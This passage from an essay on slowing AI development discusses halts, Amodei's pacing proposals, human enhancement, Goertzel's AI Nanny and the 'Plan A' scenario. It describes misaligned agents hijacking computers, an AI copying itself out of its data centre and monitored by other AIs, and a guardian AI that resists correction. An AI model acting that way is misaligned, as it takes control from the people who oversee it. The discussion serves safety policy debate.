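| Algorithms improve | Largely | Restricting research, which is hard to enforce |
| Work moves abroad or to the military | No | Including all the leading countries, with no military exemption |
| Rules produce paperwork instead of safety | No | Limits that inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips |
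| Enforcers become too powerful | To some degree | Inspecting large sites and leaving individuals alone |
| The halt becomes permanent | To some degree | Clear conditions for ending it, or an expiry date |
| An early halt discredits later warnings | No | Starting when the danger is visible enough to justify it |

A remedy for one danger of a halt can worsen another. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but present leads are short. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but risks bureaucracy, militarisation and a coup by the government itself. He thinks such a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if a popular movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A well-enforced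 international ban could prevent work from moving to the military or abroad, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also means every developer knows when to have its chips ready.

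## Can the two courses be combined?

A temporary halt helps only if something has changed by the time it ends. If researchers know no more about alignment when it ends than when it began, people face the same choice as before, and many millions have died in the meantime. So anyone who wants a delay and then a superintelligence has to explain what the delay is for. Amodei would use it to study existing AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make some people more intelligent. Goertzel proposed a moderately superhuman AI that would hold back anything stronger, and the AI Futures Project wants AI at the level of human geniuses to do most of the alignment research.

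### Studying the AI that exists

Amodei, who saw little point in a pause in 2023, now wants an extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet by hijacking computers.

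His essay of September 2026 proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve. Competition law could get in the way, so he wants governments to grant a waiver.
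3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China, he described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum that US states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

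Of these, the speed limit is the hardest to enforce. As The New Indian Express points out, Amodei's model is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, and satellites can count missiles. But from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Similarly, the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators would help because they could check from inside, but only at companies that let them in. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also thinks people will lose control without a cap on the rate of progress, but according to *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he doesn't know a good way to set one.

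Two months before Amodei's first essay, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes. He compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off.

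OpenAI responded to the statement by saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the time had come. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

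President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed something much weaker on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checks, none of which limits how fast AI may improve: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to see that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a sentence allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

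Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the slowdown, runs the company that is currently winning. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and thinks this is a reason to give people like him less power. The objection is strong against the accord, under which each company brings in its own auditor, but weaker against the November proposal, which would let legislators set the rules.

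A more basic objection is that pacing still leads to superintelligence. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that well-run companies and moderate caution can make the risk very small.

How much pacing can achieve depends on how far alignment lags behind capabilities. In the earlier invented example, AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, so superintelligence arrives after five years, while researchers take a little more than six to solve alignment. Limiting capabilities research to 1.5 times its old pace would postpone superintelligence to 6.7 years, just long enough for researchers to solve alignment first. But if alignment would have taken 20 years at the old pace instead of eight, it would take about 15 with AI's help. Capabilities research would then have to slow to about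 two thirds of the pace it had before AI began helping, and no company has proposed anything like that.

### More intelligent people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers would solve alignment even with much more time. They suggest using a long halt to increase human intelligence, so that more capable people can solve it. They hope such people would see sooner when a scheme they want to believe in won't work.

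This is a transhumanist case for restraint. Transhumanists have wanted greater intelligence from the beginning, and someone who accepts this plan gives up only one way of getting it, perhaps only temporarily. The plan also reverses the order Kurzweil expected, in which people become more intelligent largely by merging with machines that are already very capable.

The proposed methods are at very different stages:

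- *Embryo selection.* A couple using IVF produces several embryos, and a laboratory estimates from their DNA which child is likely to be the most intelligent. Companies already sell such estimates. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if the estimates captured all the relevant genetic differences. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain with the DNA data then available at about 2.5 points.
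- *Repeated selection in the laboratory.* Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells, combine them into new embryos and select again, so that several generations passed before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds might add up to 65 points. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice.
- *Gene editing.* Doctors would change many sites in an embryo's DNA at once or, more speculatively, in the brain cells of adults. Each of the known variants has a tiny effect, so they would need to make a great many changes without errors.
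- *Brain implants.* Existing ones let paralysed people move a cursor. Making a healthy person a better thinker is a different problem, and nobody knows how to solve it.
- *Uploading.* In 2024, scientists completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion.

A small rise in average IQ multiplies the number of people with very high IQs, so it matters more than it might seem to. The table assumes that IQ follows a normal curve with a starting average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which stays the same as the average rises.

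| Average gain | People per million with an IQ above 160 |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| 2.5 points (best of ten embryos, 2019 data) | About 63 |
| 11.5 points (best of ten, perfect estimates) | About 610 |
| 45 points | About 159,000 |

These figures are rough, since tests are unreliable for scores this high and a high score doesn't make someone good at alignment research. But they show why people who think alignment is extremely hard find the idea attractive.

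The problem is that the halt would have to last a long time. A child conceived three years into it would turn 25 in about its twenty-ninth year. In the earlier example, where a dangerous model needs 1,000 times as much computing power as MIRI's cap allows, the cap would hold for 28 years only if training efficiency rose by less than about 28 per cent a year, far below its historical rate. About 1.7 billion people would die in those 28 years at the present death rate, though medicine would presumably improve. Implants and editing for adults could be much faster if they worked, but they have the least evidence behind them.

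A writer at the AI Futures Project raised other objections in an online discussion of *AI 2040*. A reader had asked why its "Plan S", a sketch of a decades-long shutdown, made no use of human enhancement. The writer replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. The writer also warned that enhanced people might race to build a superintelligence and, being cleverer, build it sooner, or that a million people might start using an unsafe implant that drove them slightly insane. The reader answered that most enhanced people would want to stop such a race, and that a world whose average IQ was 45 points lower would probably never have noticed the danger of superintelligence.

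The writer conceded that raising everyone's intelligence by that much would be a far bigger change than raising a few people's, but thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI held. Most people find the idea abhorrent, and that could take two generations to change.

That leaves the smaller version, in which a few thousand unusually able people work on alignment. It is more feasible, but it would entrust everyone's future to a tiny group, which was Goertzel's complaint about the early plans for Friendly AI. It would also give governments a motive, mostly absent so far, to interfere in embryo selection. A state that needs geniuses by a deadline may pressure couples over what is now a private decision, and critics who trace transhumanism back to eugenics would then have a much stronger case.

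### A guardian machine

Goertzel wanted a machine to do the holding back. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he described an AI perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

- to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods;
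- to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its work;
- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- to leave its own goals alone, and not to increase its intelligence quickly;
- to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Such a machine would give transhumanists most of what they want from a superintelligence while the more dangerous one was postponed. It would also solve the enforcement problem, since no treaty would depend on rival governments trusting each other.

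But the Nanny's makers would first have to solve much of the control problem, since they would have to state each of these goals precisely, get it into the machine and make sure it stayed there. Goertzel could fairly say that his version is easier than Friendly AI in one respect, because a machine that hardly modifies itself doesn't have to preserve its goals through many redesigns. That does not help if the goals are slightly wrong at the start. People could no more correct a Nanny that resisted than apes can correct us, and the design is meant to stop anyone from building a rival to it. Its makers would also have to finish it before anyone built a stronger AI, so they would have to win the race they wanted to stop.

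### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan splits the Nanny's job between governments, which hold back superintelligence, and AI systems in guarded data centres, which do the research. An AI gets a guardian's powers only at the end. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

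Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). With details from *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the scenario, it goes roughly like this:

1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents, the United States proposes a deal to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it.
2. Both countries declare their chips and stop new training runs. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
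3. In the early 2030s, training resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the resulting AI.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the top human geniuses, and set billions of copies to work on alignment and most other problems.
5. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that.

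The fourth step relies on control in the narrow sense. The AI may not be fully aligned, so it works in buildings with connections so slow that copying itself out would take at least decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything it does and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one.

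The plan also gives reasons why the delay should not last much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and better chips and algorithms would in time let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. The planners also estimate that inspectors would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent that a cheating government could use. They think such a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that a million or so chips, about 5 per cent of the total, could stay unaccounted for, which would shorten that time.

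Unlike most proposals for a halt, Plan A promises that people would hardly notice any lack of progress. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, as *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports. Each citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander himself calls this part a pleasant fantasy. But if even a small part of it is right, it removes much of the transhumanist objection to waiting, because AI at the level of human geniuses might well cure diseases and slow ageing without superintelligence.

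Readers found several weaknesses in the plan. One argued that ideas are a bigger danger than chips. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that under the plan, each government lets the other see all its AI research, and they negotiate a ban on anything that worries them. If someone discovers a way to train a superintelligence on modest hardware, everybody learns of it. The reader wanted to restrict publication instead. Someone replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew the method, each could use it without the other being able to tell. This seems to be a problem for any agreement that relies on counting chips. The planners do try to slow research on algorithms, although one of them says that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

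Another reader doubted that the politics would work, because a government that really believed in superintelligence would probably seize the AI companies, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

Timing is also a problem. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If Kokotajlo, the lead planner, is right to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, the two governments would have to agree almost at once and stop training before they could verify much.

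The last step, handing control to AI, divides people who otherwise want the same delay. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz considers letting AI take charge and says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, rejects the suggestion that AI companies silently agree on a handover. Plan A keeps elected and other human leaders in charge of policy, so it gives AI less power than Goertzel would have given his Nanny, and does so later. Still, if an AI can refuse a president's order to launch missiles, people have chosen not to control it.

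### Who starts the slowdown, and who ends it?

| Proposal | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | AI beginning to automate AI research | Safety work catching up | Companies and their evaluators, then governments |
| Enhancement during a halt | An enforced international ban | Abler researchers solving alignment | Governments, relying on researchers some of whom are not yet born |
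| AI Nanny | Somebody switching it on | The Nanny ceding control within 200 years | The Nanny, following its makers' goals |
| Plan A | A deal between the United States and China | Great confidence in alignment, around 2040 | Those two governments, with others mostly observing |

Every proposal in the table requires somebody to judge whether a stronger AI would be safe, and the proposals differ in how trustworthy that judge is. Companies have an incentive to conclude that safety work has caught up. Under Plan A, the AI does most of the alignment research itself, so people would partly rely on its assessment that its successors were safe. The planners know this and would begin by using AI to check whether AI was doing honest research. Enhancement has the advantage that the judges would be human, but it is the slowest of the four proposals.

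### Does work on alignment help a halt?

A temporary halt needs alignment research. MIRI's draft treaty would lift the ban only when researchers had a long record of success, so without their work the ban would amount to relinquishment. Alignment research also needs restraint in AI development, because safety progress takes time, as Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

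The research can also persuade people that a halt is necessary. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 gave outsiders a measured example of training gone wrong.

Other alignment work may weaken the will to halt. Christiano and others developed training from human feedback as a safety technique. It made language models helpful and polite, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success started the present commercial race. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well, so the research had not brought the race forward by much. But a technique that removes visible misbehaviour also removes evidence that might have led people to demand a halt, whether or not it removes the cause. Similarly, in Binder's model, discussed earlier, a real safety improvement leads a selfish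 developer to launch instead of waiting.

How much this should worry someone depends on which course they think is more likely to work. In the earlier illustration, alignment has a 30 per cent chance of success and a halt has 10 per cent, which gives a 37 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If more research raises alignment's chance to 35 per cent, the combined chance falls only if the halt's chance drops below about 3 per cent. If alignment instead starts with a 10 per cent chance and a halt with 40, the combined chance is 46 per cent. Research that raises alignment's chance to 15 per cent then lowers the combined chance if the halt's chance drops below about 36.5 per cent. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment and hopeful about a halt therefore has reason to object to research that makes AI look even slightly safer than it is.

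Pushing for a pause can also interfere with alignment work. By Mowshowitz's account, Scott Alexander thinks a global pause requires public awareness, educated politicians and technology for checking data centres. The mass resignations he opposes might raise awareness, but they would weaken the fallback of aligning AI without a pause. As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes this fallback, careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe and release it at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin argues that this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race, since in both the supposed good guys accelerate now so that they can be careful later. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" also puts speed before caution, and it too would leave little time for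 safety work if the lead turned out to be a month or two.

Some measures, such as embedded evaluators and ways of monitoring chips, are useful whether governments halt AI or only regulate it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a single company could combine the two courses by stopping its capabilities research and moving the staff to alignment and to its existing products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, invite others to join, and resume training if nobody did. The people who care about alignment would keep their jobs and have more colleagues.

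Irving doesn't think it would be any easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. A company that pauses first faces a similar problem, since it must decide how long it can wait for the others and what counts as following its lead.
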